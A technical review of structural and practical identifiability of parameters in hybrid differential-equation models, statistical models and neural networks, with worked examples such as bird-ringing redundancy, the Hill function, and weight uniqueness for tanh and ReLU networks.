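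Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, worked out the theory for ideal data. One of their examples is the kx + g(x) problem for an oscillator with position X and velocity V:

Ẋ = V, V̇ = f(X) − kX − cV.

The function f is unknown, so a change in the stiffness k can be offset by adding a linear term to f, and neither k nor f is identifiable. The damping constant c does not have this problem because it multiplies the velocity, and f depends only on position.

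Their analysis of two substances that activate each other shows how much the arrangement of the equations matters. The model is

Ẋ₁ = f(X₂) − dX₁, Ẋ₂ = X₁ − dX₂,

and the investigator measures only X₂. The second equation gives X₁ = Ẋ₂ + dX₂, and substituting this into the first gives

Ẍ₂ + 2dẊ₂ + d²X₂ − f(X₂) = 0.

A different f could offset a change in the term d²X₂, but not a change in 2dẊ₂, because f does not depend on Ẋ₂. The data therefore determine d, and then f, so the unknown constant and the unknown function are both identifiable from half of the state.

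Loman and colleagues also identify hybrids whose physical part contributes nothing. Suppose an investigator measures every state variable, and each equation adds an unknown function of the whole state to a known term with unknown parameters. The data then determine only the total rate of change in each equation, so the physical parameters could take any value. A neural ordinary differential equation, in which networks supply the entire right-hand side, would provide the same information.

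For more complicated hybrids, researchers have mostly looked for better training methods. The method in Takeishi (2026), *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, favours network weights that keep the loss low when they change slightly. The hypothesis is that the right physical parameter makes the network's task easier, so its weights don't need to be finely tuned. One test used measurements from a real wind tunnel and a rough physical model of the pressure with one unknown constant. Ordinary training gave a prediction error of 53.1 and an error of 0.696 in the constant. The best variant of the new method had a similar prediction error, 50.9, but an error of 0.019 in the constant. The constant's true value is unknown, so Takeishi measured the errors in it against a published reference value. The comparison still shows that a model can predict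 well without estimating the physics accurately.

Takeishi also tested the remedy of keeping g small. On simulated data from an oscillator with a cubic force, this remedy gave an error of 0.187 in the linear force constant, compared with 0.013 for the new method. The bias in the x³ example above is a likely reason for the larger error. Takeishi does not claim that the new method always finds the correct value, and describes a general theory of identification for hybrid models as an open problem.

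Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, instead change the model. They consider models with unobserved random variables. In a model of a pendulum, for example, the frequency enters through a known equation, and a network with its own hidden variable z accounts for damping and outside forces. If z is standard normal, then so is −z, and a flexible network can compensate for the change of sign. Many nonlinear transformations of z also leave its distribution unchanged. The frequency cannot be transformed in this way by itself, but the network can fit so much of the motion that training stops improving the frequency.

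Their solution is to let the distribution of z depend on a few other recordings from the same pendulum. They prove that this can make the model identifiable under assumptions about the form of that distribution, and they report much better recovery in experiments. The method requires knowing which recordings come from the same system.

Physics-informed neural networks use known equations differently. The network represents the solution of an equation, such as the voltage over time, and the training loss penalises any departure from the equation. Unknown physical constants can be trained along with the weights. The equation limits which solutions are acceptable, but *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) caution that such constraints do not in general remove non-identifiability. Penuela and Ouerdane (2025), in *The curse of dimensionality*,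 found an instance in a simple electronic filter made of a resistor and a capacitor. Their networks predicted the filter's behaviour accurately but did not recover unique physical parameters when more than two were unknown. Some ambiguity is present in the circuit equation itself,

RC·V̇ = V_in − V,

where V_in is the input voltage and V the output voltage. Resistance R and capacitance C enter only as a product, like a and b in the product model.

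It is sensible to check the equations for structural identifiability before training. *PBPK-iPINNs* (2025) does this for a four-compartment model of a drug in the brain. If the model fails the test, it fixes selected parameters, though an error in a fixed value can carry over to the estimates of the others. It assesses practical identifiability after the fit.

### Practical identifiability and the profile likelihood

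To find out whether real data are good enough to determine a parameter, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, recommend the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes one parameter at a trial value, adjusts all the others to fit the data as well as possible, and records the log-likelihood. Repeating this over a range of trial values gives a curve:

ℓ(ψ) = max over the other parameters of log L(ψ, other parameters).

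The values of ψ where the curve is within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. This cutoff is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

If the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, the curve is flat along the equivalent values because the other parameters can compensate exactly. If it is practically non-identifiable, the curve has a maximum, but on at least one side it never falls to the threshold. If it is identifiable, the curve crosses the threshold on both sides.

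The Hill function, a common model of biological responses, shows a structurally identifiable parameter that data can leave loose. It gives the response to a concentration x as

h(x) = V xⁿ / (xⁿ + Kⁿ).

V is the maximum response, K is the concentration that produces half of it, and n sets how steeply the response rises. A complete, noise-free curve determines all three if they are positive. Suppose V = K = 1 and n = 4, and a biologist measures the response at concentrations 0.1, 1 and 10 with a standard error of 0.03. The true responses are 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.9999. With n = 50, they would be 0, 0.5 and 1 to many decimal places.

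Suppose for simplicity that the three measurements fall exactly on the true curve. Fixing n at 1 and re-fitting V and K lowers the log-likelihood by about 3.5, so the data exclude that value. At n = 1.5 the drop is only about 0.5, and at n = 50 it is practically zero. The confidence interval therefore has a lower end between 1 and 1.5 and no upper end. The biologist can conclude that the response is fairly steep but not how steep. If one more measurement, at x = 1.5 where the curve is still rising, also fell on the true curve (at 0.835), the drop at n = 8 would be about 5, and the interval would have an upper end below 8. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* reports a similar result for simulated data, which determined V and K but not n.

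The Fisher information matrix is much less useful in this example. From the original three measurements, it gives a 95% interval for n of roughly 4 ± 255, which includes negative exponents and misses the lower limit that the data do provide. Wieland and colleagues criticise such intervals because they describe the likelihood only near its maximum, are always symmetric, and can make a practical failure of identifiability look like a structural one.

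Loman and Baker extend the profile likelihood to universal differential equations by re-fitting the network's weights at every trial value of a physical parameter. The threshold of 1.92 comes from theory for regular models, so it is a rougher guide when the re-fitting includes a network. To check whether the data determine the unknown function, they train the model repeatedly from different random starting weights, usually keep 100 to 200 good fits, and compare the resulting functions. A wide spread shows that the data do not determine the function, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that they do, because training may have missed other functions that fit equally well.

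Their results are more encouraging than the kx + g(x) example suggests. In simulated chemical and biological systems, replacing a known reaction rate with a small network often did little harm to the identifiability of the remaining parameters. Requiring the learned rate to rise or fall steadily with concentration, where biology justified it, could also improve identifiability substantially. However, the networks had at most 12 hidden units, and the other terms in the equations were correct.

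In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) use practical identifiability to choose the network itself. They simulated an oscillator and compared a conventional network of 1,362 parameters with a 32-parameter network that their method selected. The large network had a singular Fisher information matrix. On a new starting position, its errors were 12% and 14% for the two state variables, compared with about 4% for the small network. The two networks were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of identifiability.

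A further experiment held the network fixed and varied the data. In a hybrid version of the oscillator with 33 parameters, the widest confidence interval was 881% when all the data came from one starting position and 278% when the same amount of data was split between two. Wieland and colleagues' definition of practical identifiability requires only finite intervals, so even the parameter with the 881% interval would qualify, though few people would call it well determined. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto then removed small weights with intervals above 100% and re-fitted the rest, which brought the maximum down to 84%. Part of this reduction is automatic, because the procedure deletes some of the least certain parameters before measuring uncertainty again.

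## How can one test whether a model is identifiable?

Checking every pair of parameter values for equivalence is impossible, so the usual tests calculate a rank instead. For a model with p parameters, the procedure is:

1. Write an exhaustive summary κ(θ), chosen so that κ(θ) = κ(θ′) exactly when θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent. The coefficients of a transfer function are one example.
2. Differentiate every entry of κ with respect to every parameter. This gives the derivative matrix J, with one row for each entry and one column for each parameter.
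3. Find the rank of J at a typical parameter value. If it is p, the parameters are locally identifiable at almost all values.
4. If the rank is below p, solve Jα = 0. Each solution α is a direction in which the parameters can move without changing κ to first order. Find the combinations that stay constant along these directions, and use them as new parameters.
5. Once the rank is full, solve κ(θ′) = κ(θ) for θ′ to see whether θ is the only solution.

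A model whose J has rank below p at typical values is parameter-redundant. In *Detecting parameter redundancy* (1997), Catchpole and Morgan established necessary and sufficient conditions for redundancy in a wide class of models with data from the exponential family, which includes the normal, Poisson and binomial distributions. Cole notes that a 2010 joint paper extended the rank test to any exhaustive summary, four years before Ran and Hu published the same result for learning machines.

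### A reparameterisation worked in full

*Parameter redundancy in discrete state-space and integrated models* (Cole and McCrea, 2016) applies the procedure to bird ringing. Researchers ring young birds, and people who later find the birds dead report some of the rings. A bird survives its first year with probability φ₁ and each later year with probability φₐ. If it dies, its ring is reported with probability λ₁ for a death in the first year and λₐ for a later death.

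The log-likelihood for three years of ringing has nine terms, but all of them depend on the probabilities that somebody reports a bird in its first, second or third year:

κ = ( (1 − φ₁)λ₁, φ₁(1 − φₐ)λₐ, φ₁φₐ(1 − φₐ)λₐ ).

With the parameters in the order (φ₁, φₐ, λ₁, λₐ), the derivative matrix has the rows

(−λ₁, 0, 1 − φ₁, 0),

((1 − φₐ)λₐ, −φ₁λₐ, 0, φ₁(1 − φₐ)),

(φₐ(1 − φₐ)λₐ, φ₁(1 − 2φₐ)λₐ, 0, φ₁φₐ(1 − φₐ)).

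The rank is three and there are four parameters, so one direction is flat. Solving Jα = 0 gives, up to scale,

α = ( −φ₁, 0, −φ₁λ₁/(1 − φ₁), λₐ ).

The zero in the second position means that φₐ does not change along the flat direction, so φₐ is identifiable. Any other estimable combination f must also stay constant, which gives the equation

−φ₁ ∂f/∂φ₁ − [φ₁λ₁/(1 − φ₁)] ∂f/∂λ₁ + λₐ ∂f/∂λₐ = 0.

Both φ₁λₐ and (1 − φ₁)λ₁ satisfy it. Call them β₂ and β₁. The summary becomes

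κ = ( β₁, β₂(1 − φₐ), β₂φₐ(1 − φₐ) ),

and its derivative matrix with respect to (β₁, β₂, φₐ) has determinant β₂(1 − φₐ)², which is positive unless β₂ = 0 or φₐ = 1. The new model has full rank. It is also globally identifiable away from these exceptions, since the third entry divided by the second gives φₐ, after which the second gives β₂. Later years add only terms of the form β₂φₐᵏ(1 − φₐ), so a longer study would leave the original model redundant.

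First-year survival, probably the parameter an ecologist most wants to know, cannot be recovered. The values (φ₁, φₐ, λ₁, λₐ) = (0.5, 0.8, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.05, 0.0125) both give report probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0016. An analyst could assume λ₁ = λₐ, which makes φ₁ = β₂/(β₁ + β₂) identifiable. But this gives φ₁ = 0.5 in both cases, and the true value in the second is 0.8. Cole and McCrea recommend looking for other data, such as a census of the same population, because a joint model can have full rank even when the separate models do not.

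The rank also doesn't measure how precisely a parameter can be estimated. In the lapwing data printed by Cole and McCrea, researchers ringed 1,147 birds in 1963, and people reported 13 of them that year, 4 in 1964 and 1 in 1965. Over these three years, the estimate of φₐ depends heavily on a single bird, even though the parameter is identifiable.

### Rothenberg's theorem and the regular point

The theorem behind the rank test uses the Fisher information matrix G. For a regression model with standard normal noise, G has the same flat directions as the derivative matrix of the mean output over all inputs that occur. Rothenberg's equivalence between local identifiability and an invertible G holds under weak conditions, the most important of which is that the parameter value is a regular point. The reading notes *Rothenberg (1971)* define this as a point around which the rank of G is constant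 throughout some neighbourhood. (A regular point is a single parameter value, and a singular model can have many of them.)

The constant-rank condition is needed only when G is not invertible. If G is invertible at a point, it is also invertible nearby, so the point is automatically regular and the parameters are locally identifiable. If G is not invertible, showing that the parameters are not locally identifiable requires a curve of parameter values that all give the same distribution. When G has constant rank near the point, every nearby point has a direction α with αᵀGα = 0, and α can be chosen to vary smoothly, so one can follow it to trace a curve. Because αᵀGα = 0, the log-likelihood has zero slope along this curve for almost every possible observation, so the distribution does not change.

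Without constant rank there may be no curve to follow. Take a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean θ³. Different values of θ have different cubes, so θ is globally identifiable. The derivative of the log-likelihood is 3θ²(y − θ³), and averaging its square gives

G(θ) = 9θ⁴.

The Fisher information G(θ) is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so zero is not a regular point. θ is still identifiable there despite G(0) = 0, because the distribution changes as θ moves away from zero. The change is slow, though. The divergence from 0 to θ is θ⁶/2, which has no second-order term, and G measures only that term. If we use the mean m = θ³ as the parameter, the information is 1 everywhere and zero becomes a regular point.

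In the product model y = abx + ε, the point (a, b) = (1, 2) is regular, and the theorem correctly rules out local identifiability there. The rank drops at (0, 0), so the theorem does not apply at that point, although the parameters are not identifiable there either. When the rank drops at an isolated point, the parameters may or may not be identifiable, so one has to examine the distributions themselves.

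### Full rank and global identifiability

Ran and Hu made a stronger claim for the rank test in *Determining structural identifiability of parameter learning machines*. In their first theorem, they claimed that the parameters of a machine with several inputs and outputs are globally identifiable if and only if the matrix of partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ has full column rank. In another theorem, they made a similar claim for stochastic models, under further conditions.

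Cole refuted the first claim with the machine

y₁ = a²x₁ + b²x₂, y₂ = ax₁.

Its derivative matrix is

( 2ax₁, 2bx₂ ; x₁, 0 ),

with determinant −2bx₁x₂. The rank is two whenever b and both inputs are non-zero. Yet (a, b) = (1, 2) and (1, −2) both give y₁ = x₁ + 4x₂ and y₂ = x₁. The second output fixes the sign of a, but nothing fixes the sign of b. The claim fails in the other direction as well. At b = 0 the rank drops to one, although b² = 0 has only one solution, and this is the same effect as in the θ³ example.

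The second counterexample is one that Ran and Hu had themselves classified as globally identifiable. It has two hidden states, both starting at zero, and an observer sees only x₂:

x₁(t + 1) = θ₁x₁(t) + ε(t), x₂(t + 1) = x₁(t) + θ₂x₂(t).

A disturbance ε(0) of size one produces a response of 1 at time 2, θ₁ + θ₂ at time 3 and θ₁² + θ₁θ₂ + θ₂² at time 4. The last two form an exhaustive summary, and the determinant of their derivative matrix is θ₂ − θ₁, so the rank is full unless the parameters are equal. But swapping θ₁ and θ₂ leaves both expressions unchanged, so the values (0, 2) and (2, 0), for example, give identical output.

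Rank therefore settles local identifiability only. It describes what happens when the parameters change slightly, and both of these ambiguities need a jump. For a global answer one must take the fifth step and solve the equations. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two responses. Since s₁² − s₂ = θ₁θ₂, the parameters are the roots of

z² − s₁z + (s₁² − s₂) = 0.

The roots can be ordered in two ways, so the model is locally but not globally identifiable. Neither example is parameter-redundant, because no smaller set of parameters could describe the same model. A convention such as b > 0 or θ₁ < θ₂ removes the ambiguity.

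For some families, a rank test is enough to establish global identifiability. Rothenberg proved that every parameter value is globally identifiable if an exponential-family distribution is written in its natural parameters and G is invertible on a convex set containing all allowed values. The natural parameters are the ones that multiply functions of the data in the log-density. The result need not hold for other parameters. A normal distribution with variance 1 and mean b² belongs to the exponential family and has information 4b², but b and −b are equivalent because b is not the natural parameter.

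### Symbolic, algebraic and numerical methods

A computer algebra system can compute the rank of J with the parameters kept as symbols. The result is exact and holds for almost all parameter values, and the same calculation gives the flat directions. *An identifying function approach for determining structural identifiability of parameter learning machines* (Ran and Hu, 2014) also uses the derivative matrix to construct independent identifiable functions. However, the formulas in J can grow large enough to require a great deal of memory.

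One remedy is to differentiate symbolically and then substitute numbers for the parameters. *A Hybrid Symbolic-Numerical Method for Determining Model Structure* (Choquet and Cole, 2012) introduced this approach, which evaluates the rank of the derivative matrix at five random points. In exact arithmetic, the rank at any one point cannot exceed the typical rank, so one takes the largest of the five. *Parameter redundancy and identifiability in hidden Markov models* (Cole, 2019) applies the method to a model of annual counts of large earthquakes, with nine parameters and three hidden states, each with its own average count. With eight years of data, the ranks at the five points were 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The largest is less than the number of parameters, so the model is redundant. A ninth year of data raises the rank to nine.

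Purely numerical tests often use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood, at the fitted parameters. They classify a model as non-identifiable if the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, divided by its largest, is below a threshold. Cole simulated a two-state version of the earthquake model 100 times in each of several settings. In a deliberately redundant version with 100 observations, a threshold of 10⁻⁹ times the number of parameters detected the redundancy in only 10% of simulations. Raising the threshold to 10⁻⁶ times the number of parameters detected every case, but with ten observations it also wrongly classified 47% of the simulations of an identifiable version as non-identifiable. Cole advises against the method for hidden Markov models and prefers profile likelihoods, though these can't reliably distinguish a flat curve from a nearly flat one.

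For differential equations, differential algebra can often deliver a global answer. It eliminates the unmeasured states and leaves equations that contain only inputs, outputs, their derivatives and the parameters. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, analyses a standard model of viral infection with healthy cells T, infected cells I and virus V:

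Ṫ = s − dT − βTV, İ = βTV − δI, V̇ = pI − cV.

A laboratory measures only V. Differentiating the last equation and substituting the second gives

V̈ + (c + δ)V̇ + cδV = βpTV.

Call the left side L. Then pT = L/(βV), and putting this into the first equation removes T:

d/dt(L/V) + d·(L/V) + βL = βps.

The parameters now appear only in the combinations d, β, c + δ, cδ and ps, all of which are identifiable. The values of p and s cannot be determined separately, because doubling T, I and s while halving p leaves V unchanged. The rates c and δ are the two roots of a quadratic, so their values can be found, but not which value belongs to which rate. Knowing the initial value of T would separate p from s but would not settle which root is c. To settle that, Alsammani cites evidence that free HIV particles live about 0.3 days on average and infected cells about 2.2 days, which implies c > δ.

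This method can also mislead, because one experiment does not always determine the coefficients of the final equations. Alsammani gives a model with a constant state x and outputs y₁ = x and y₂ = θx + θ². The elimination leaves θ as a coefficient, so θ looks globally identifiable. But a single experiment yields only two numbers, and if y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 6, θ could be 2 or −3. The older program DAISY reports global identifiability for this model. StructuralIdentifiability.jl, a current open-source package, gives the same label but warns that it holds only for several experiments with different starting values.

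| Method | What it can establish | Main limitation | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic rank | Local identifiability and estimable combinations | Formulas may exceed memory | Maple |
| Rank at random points, in exact arithmetic modulo a large prime | Local identifiability, with a small chance of error | Equations must be ratios of polynomials | StructuralIdentifiability.jl |
| Taylor series of the output | Local identifiability, and global in some versions | High-order derivatives become large | GenSSI, STRIKE-GOLDD, SIAN |
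| Differential algebra | Global identifiability and estimable combinations | Running time is hard to predict | DAISY, COMBOS, StructuralIdentifiability.jl |
| Rank in ordinary floating-point arithmetic | Approximate rank for large models | Depends on a cutoff | Standard numerical libraries |

Miao and colleagues wrote in 2011 that few practitioners used structural methods, because the computations were heavy and mature programs were lacking. Software has improved a great deal since then. On a laptop, Alsammani's small examples took less than 0.02 seconds for the local test and 0.2 seconds for the global one. A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict how long a test will take. In published benchmarks that Alsammani cites, a drug model with 4 states and 7 parameters took about 400 seconds, a cell-signalling model with 12 states and 22 parameters took about 40, and another with 15 states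 did not finish within five hours. Newer versions may be faster. Maclaren, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) use a different method, Invariant Image Reparameterisation, which treats structural and practical non-identifiability together.

Symbolic programs can handle some neural networks inside differential equations. The output of a tanh unit, h = tanh(w·x + b), satisfies ḣ = (1 − h²) w·ẋ, so h can be added as a state to a model built from polynomials. This doesn't work for ReLU units, which have no such equation, or for large networks, because every tanh unit adds a state. The result can also depend on which state is added. For the growth model Ċ = rCᵅ with Ċ measured, adding the state rCᵅ correctly shows that r and α are identifiable. Adding Cᵅ instead makes r look non-identifiable, because the program doesn't account for the new state's starting value depending on C.

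### Can one trust the rank of a network's Jacobian?

For an ordinary feedforward network, the outputs on a sample of inputs take the place of κ, and J is the network's Jacobian, which standard software computes by automatic differentiation. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sample a probe set. The rank of J is a lower bound on the number of independent ways the function can change. Ten inputs to a network with one output give J ten rows, so its rank cannot exceed ten, however many weights are identifiable. One should therefore add inputs until the rank stops rising.

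Rounding is a harder problem, because the rank is the number of non-zero singular values and a computer seldom returns an exact zero. The singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond along a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the analyst must choose a cutoff below which they count as zero. In the one-unit network y = v tanh(w·x) + ε, every derivative with respect to w is proportional to v. At v = 10⁻¹⁰ and an ordinary value of w, the exact rank is m + 1 for m inputs, but a cutoff at 10⁻⁹ of the largest singular value gives a rank of one.

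Many programs form the smaller matrix JᵀJ, which can make this worse because its eigenvalues are the squares of J's singular values. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that forming JᵀJ loses singular values below the square root of the rounding error, or about 10⁻⁸ of the largest in double precision. Working with J directly preserves much smaller ones.

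Numerical rank tests in double precision can fail for deep attention networks. In *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026), a Jacobian with 96 columns had an exact rank of 52, but double precision with a relative cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ gave 40. Calculations with 120 digits showed that the twelve missing singular values were positive but below the cutoff, so adding digits without lowering the cutoff did not correct the rank. In a smaller four-layer example, the smallest nonzero singular value was about 4 × 10⁻⁹², so the corresponding parameter direction is mathematically identifiable but could never be estimated from an experiment.

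Numerical tests may not yet be able to settle the question for very large models. *HessFormer* (2025) found a huge concentration of Hessian eigenvalues near zero in foundation models, but could not determine whether the matrix has low rank or just very many nearly flat directions. Matveev and colleagues argue that exact redundancy is too narrow a notion for compression, and instead count the directions needed to recover a trained network's performance to a chosen tolerance. When a student network learned from a smaller teacher network, this count rose by 10.8 per added neuron up to the teacher's width and by only 1.7 per neuron beyond it, although each neuron added 21 parameters. The count is useful for compression, but it depends on the tolerance and is not a test of identifiability.

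A sensible minimum is to vary the cutoff below which singular values count as zero. *Flat oceans* used 10⁻⁹ of the largest singular value, repeated the count at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², and labelled rank deficiencies without a clear gap in the singular values "numerical kernels". Full rank is good evidence of local identifiability if the smallest singular value is far above the rounding error. A rank deficiency is weaker evidence against local identifiability, unless one can name the transformations that cause the deficiency.

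Known symmetries can be used to check a computed rank, because each independent continuous symmetry lowers the highest possible rank by one. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes a two-layer network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose units raise their input to a power. The network has eight weights, but its Jacobian has rank six. Rescaling each hidden unit accounts for the difference of two, so nothing else is redundant at typical weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) also removes the known symmetries before looking for maximal rank. If a larger network's computed rank equals the number of weights minus the number of independent symmetries, and the singular values show a clear gap, a further redundancy at those weights is unlikely.

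## Which parameters of a neural network or mixture can be recovered?

Rank tests show whether a network's parameters are unique among nearby values, but they cannot rule out distant values that give the same function. For several families of networks and mixtures, mathematicians have proved that, except at certain parameter values, the only alternatives come from familiar symmetries, such as reordering the units. These theorems assume the function or distribution is known exactly, so they show only what can be recovered in principle.

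### Tanh networks with one hidden layer

A network with one input and m hidden tanh units computes

f(x) = d + Σ aⱼ tanh(bⱼx + cⱼ).

Sussmann's 1992 theorem concerns irreducible networks. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* lists four defects that make a network reducible:

- Some aⱼ is zero, so the unit has no effect on the output.
- Some bⱼ is zero, so the unit only adds a constant.
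- Two units have the same b and c, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
- Two units have exactly opposite b and c, so only the difference of their outgoing weights matters.

A network has none of these defects, and is called irreducible, exactly when no smaller network of this kind computes the same function. Sussmann's theorem shows that the only ways to change an irreducible network's parameters without changing its function are to reorder the units and to flip the signs of all three of a unit's numbers together. An irreducible network with three units therefore has 2³·3! = 48 equivalent parameter settings, including the original.

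One way to see why comes from the first step of a proof for deep networks by Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. The values of f at real x also determine its values at complex x. There tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = (k + ½)πi for every whole number k, so unit j gives f a column of evenly spaced poles at

x = −cⱼ/bⱼ + (k + ½)πi/bⱼ.

The horizontal position of the column gives cⱼ/bⱼ, the spacing gives |bⱼ|, and the strength of each pole gives aⱼ/bⱼ. These three numbers determine (aⱼ, bⱼ, cⱼ) up to a common sign. If two columns have the same horizontal position, the unit with the larger |b| has the pole nearest the real axis, and the other unit cannot cancel it. One can identify that unit, subtract it from f and continue with the rest. The method fails only if two such units have the same |b|, which irreducibility excludes.

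Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, connected one-hidden-layer networks with the theory of dynamical systems by describing a network by a rational function. A compartmental model's transfer function is also a rational function.

Reducible networks have many more equivalent settings. With two units, one can write 2 tanh(x) as 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(x), or as 2 tanh(x) plus a unit with zero outgoing weight and any incoming weight. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity* proves that all equivalent settings of a reducible network form one connected set. If one unit has zero outgoing weight, one can give it the incoming weights of a second unit and gradually shift the second unit's outgoing weight to the first. The second unit's incoming weights can then change freely. If half the available units are enough to compute the function, a path of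 at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings. The paper also gives a test of equivalence, which removes the unnecessary units from each setting, makes every remaining b positive, and sorts the units. Two settings are equivalent if and only if the results match.

### Deep networks with tanh and similar units

Fefferman and Markel announced in 1993 that the output of a deep tanh network determines its weights and biases up to the same reorderings and sign flips. It even determines the number of layers and the number of units in each. The theorem holds under three conditions, which Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, restate as follows:

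- No bias is zero, and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.
- No weight is zero.
- For two weights leading from one unit to two units of the next layer, the ratio is not a fraction with a denominator of at most 100D², where D is the width of that next layer.

Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet all three with probability one.

The proof again uses poles. Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the input to the second layer grows without bound, so the second layer's tanh passes through infinitely many poles. The poles of the second layer therefore accumulate around each pole of the first, and those of the third around each pole of the second. Keeping only the singular points where others accumulate removes one layer, and the number of times one can do this gives the depth. The last points to remain are the evenly spaced columns of the first layer, which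 give its weights, and the proof then works through the later layers in turn. The condition on ratios ensures that the columns can be told apart, since a column at the odd integers and another at the even integers, for example, together look exactly like a single column at all the integers.

Vlačić and Bölcskei object that these conditions exclude many practical networks, since they forbid zero biases and missing connections. They show that, whatever the activation function, the parameters can be recovered only if no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias. They prove that this "no-clones" condition is also sufficient for certain specially constructed activation functions. Some of these functions are arbitrarily close to tanh, the logistic function and many others, but the theorem does not cover tanh itself.

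This closeness is less helpful than it sounds. The clipped ReLU, ρ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), satisfies

ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x − 1)

for every x, so one unit does the same work as two others and the weights are not unique. The theorem nevertheless supplies an activation function within a billionth of ρ for which they are unique. With that function, the two sides of the equation would differ by at most two billionths, and no realistic experiment could tell the two networks apart.

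### ReLU networks

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that in a network without activation functions, multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. ReLU networks allow much less freedom. Their hidden units can be reordered, and a unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by a positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. For example, 3·max(0, 2x − 4) equals max(0, 6x − 12).

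The remaining information is in the kinks, the points where the function's slope jumps. The unit v·max(0, wx + b) has a kink at x = −b/w, where its slope changes by v|w|. In the example, the kink is at 2 and the slope changes by 6, whichever values of v and w give that product. With several inputs, the kink of a first-layer unit runs along the whole hyperplane w·x + b = 0. Kinks from later layers usually bend where they cross those of earlier layers, so one can identify the first layer by its straight kinks.

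Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, turn this into a proof that recovers one layer after another. They require four things of every hidden layer:

1. Its weight matrix has full row rank, so the layer is no wider than the one before it.
2. Every unit's kink passes through the interior of the region that the observed inputs reach.
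3. The later layers respond to the unit wherever its kink occurs, so that the kink shows in the output.
4. The kinks of the later layers do not contain a complete hyperplane within that region, which could pass for a kink of this layer.

If two networks with the same layer sizes both meet these conditions and give the same outputs on the observed inputs, their parameters are the same up to reordering and positive rescaling, and the networks therefore give the same outputs on all other inputs. The observed inputs must fill a region with positive volume, so a finite dataset is not enough.

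One of their counterexamples has two inputs and three hidden units, which violates the first condition:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

Flipping the sign of every first-layer weight leaves f unchanged, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z and the three values of z always add up to zero. At (3, 1), for example, the original terms are 2, 2 and 0, and the flipped terms are 0, 0 and 4. No reordering or positive rescaling produces the flipped network. In another counterexample, the observed region is too small. If all inputs are at least 1, max(0, x + a) − a equals x for every positive a, because the kink at −a lies outside the region, so these inputs cannot determine a.

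ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, which are continuous families of equivalent parameters that rescaling does not explain. Unlike the exceptions for tanh, these can occupy regions of positive volume. A network with two hidden layers of one unit each is enough to show this:

y = v·max(0, u·max(0, wx + b) + c) + d.

If v and w are not zero, the number of independent parameters needed to describe the network's function depends on the signs of u and c. One would expect four, because the network has six parameters and rescaling its two hidden units accounts for two.

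| Signs | Behaviour of the second unit | Numbers that fix the function |
|---|---|---|
| u < 0, c > 0 | Switches off partway | 4: two kink positions and two constant levels |
| u > 0, c > 0 | Always on | 3: one kink position, one slope and one constant |
| u > 0, c < 0 | Off wherever the first unit is off, which hides the first kink | 3: one kink position, one slope and one constant |
| u < 0, c < 0 | Always off | 1: the constant d |

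Elisenda Grigsby and colleagues call this local count the functional dimension. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved that every architecture with no layer narrower than its input has some parameter settings without hidden symmetries. Their experiments with randomly initialised networks suggested that such settings become rarer with depth and more common with width.

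Skip connections restrict the ordinary symmetries. They add a residual block's input to its output, so any reordering or rescaling of the output channels must match that of the input channels. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* uses kinks to analyse convolutional and residual ReLU networks.

Uniqueness does not guarantee that similar functions have similar weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a theorem that covers every architecture with at least three units in its first hidden layer and every activation function in practical use. For each such combination, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink uniformly to zero while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit.

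### Networks with polynomial units

Some of the most complete results for deep networks concern units that raise their input to a power r. These networks allow reordering and rescaling, since (cz)ʳ = cʳzʳ. Whether they allow anything else depends on r and the widths of the layers. Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output. With r = 2,

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

and any other rotation of the inputs works equally well, so the weights belong to a continuous family. With r = 3, this no longer happens at typical weights.

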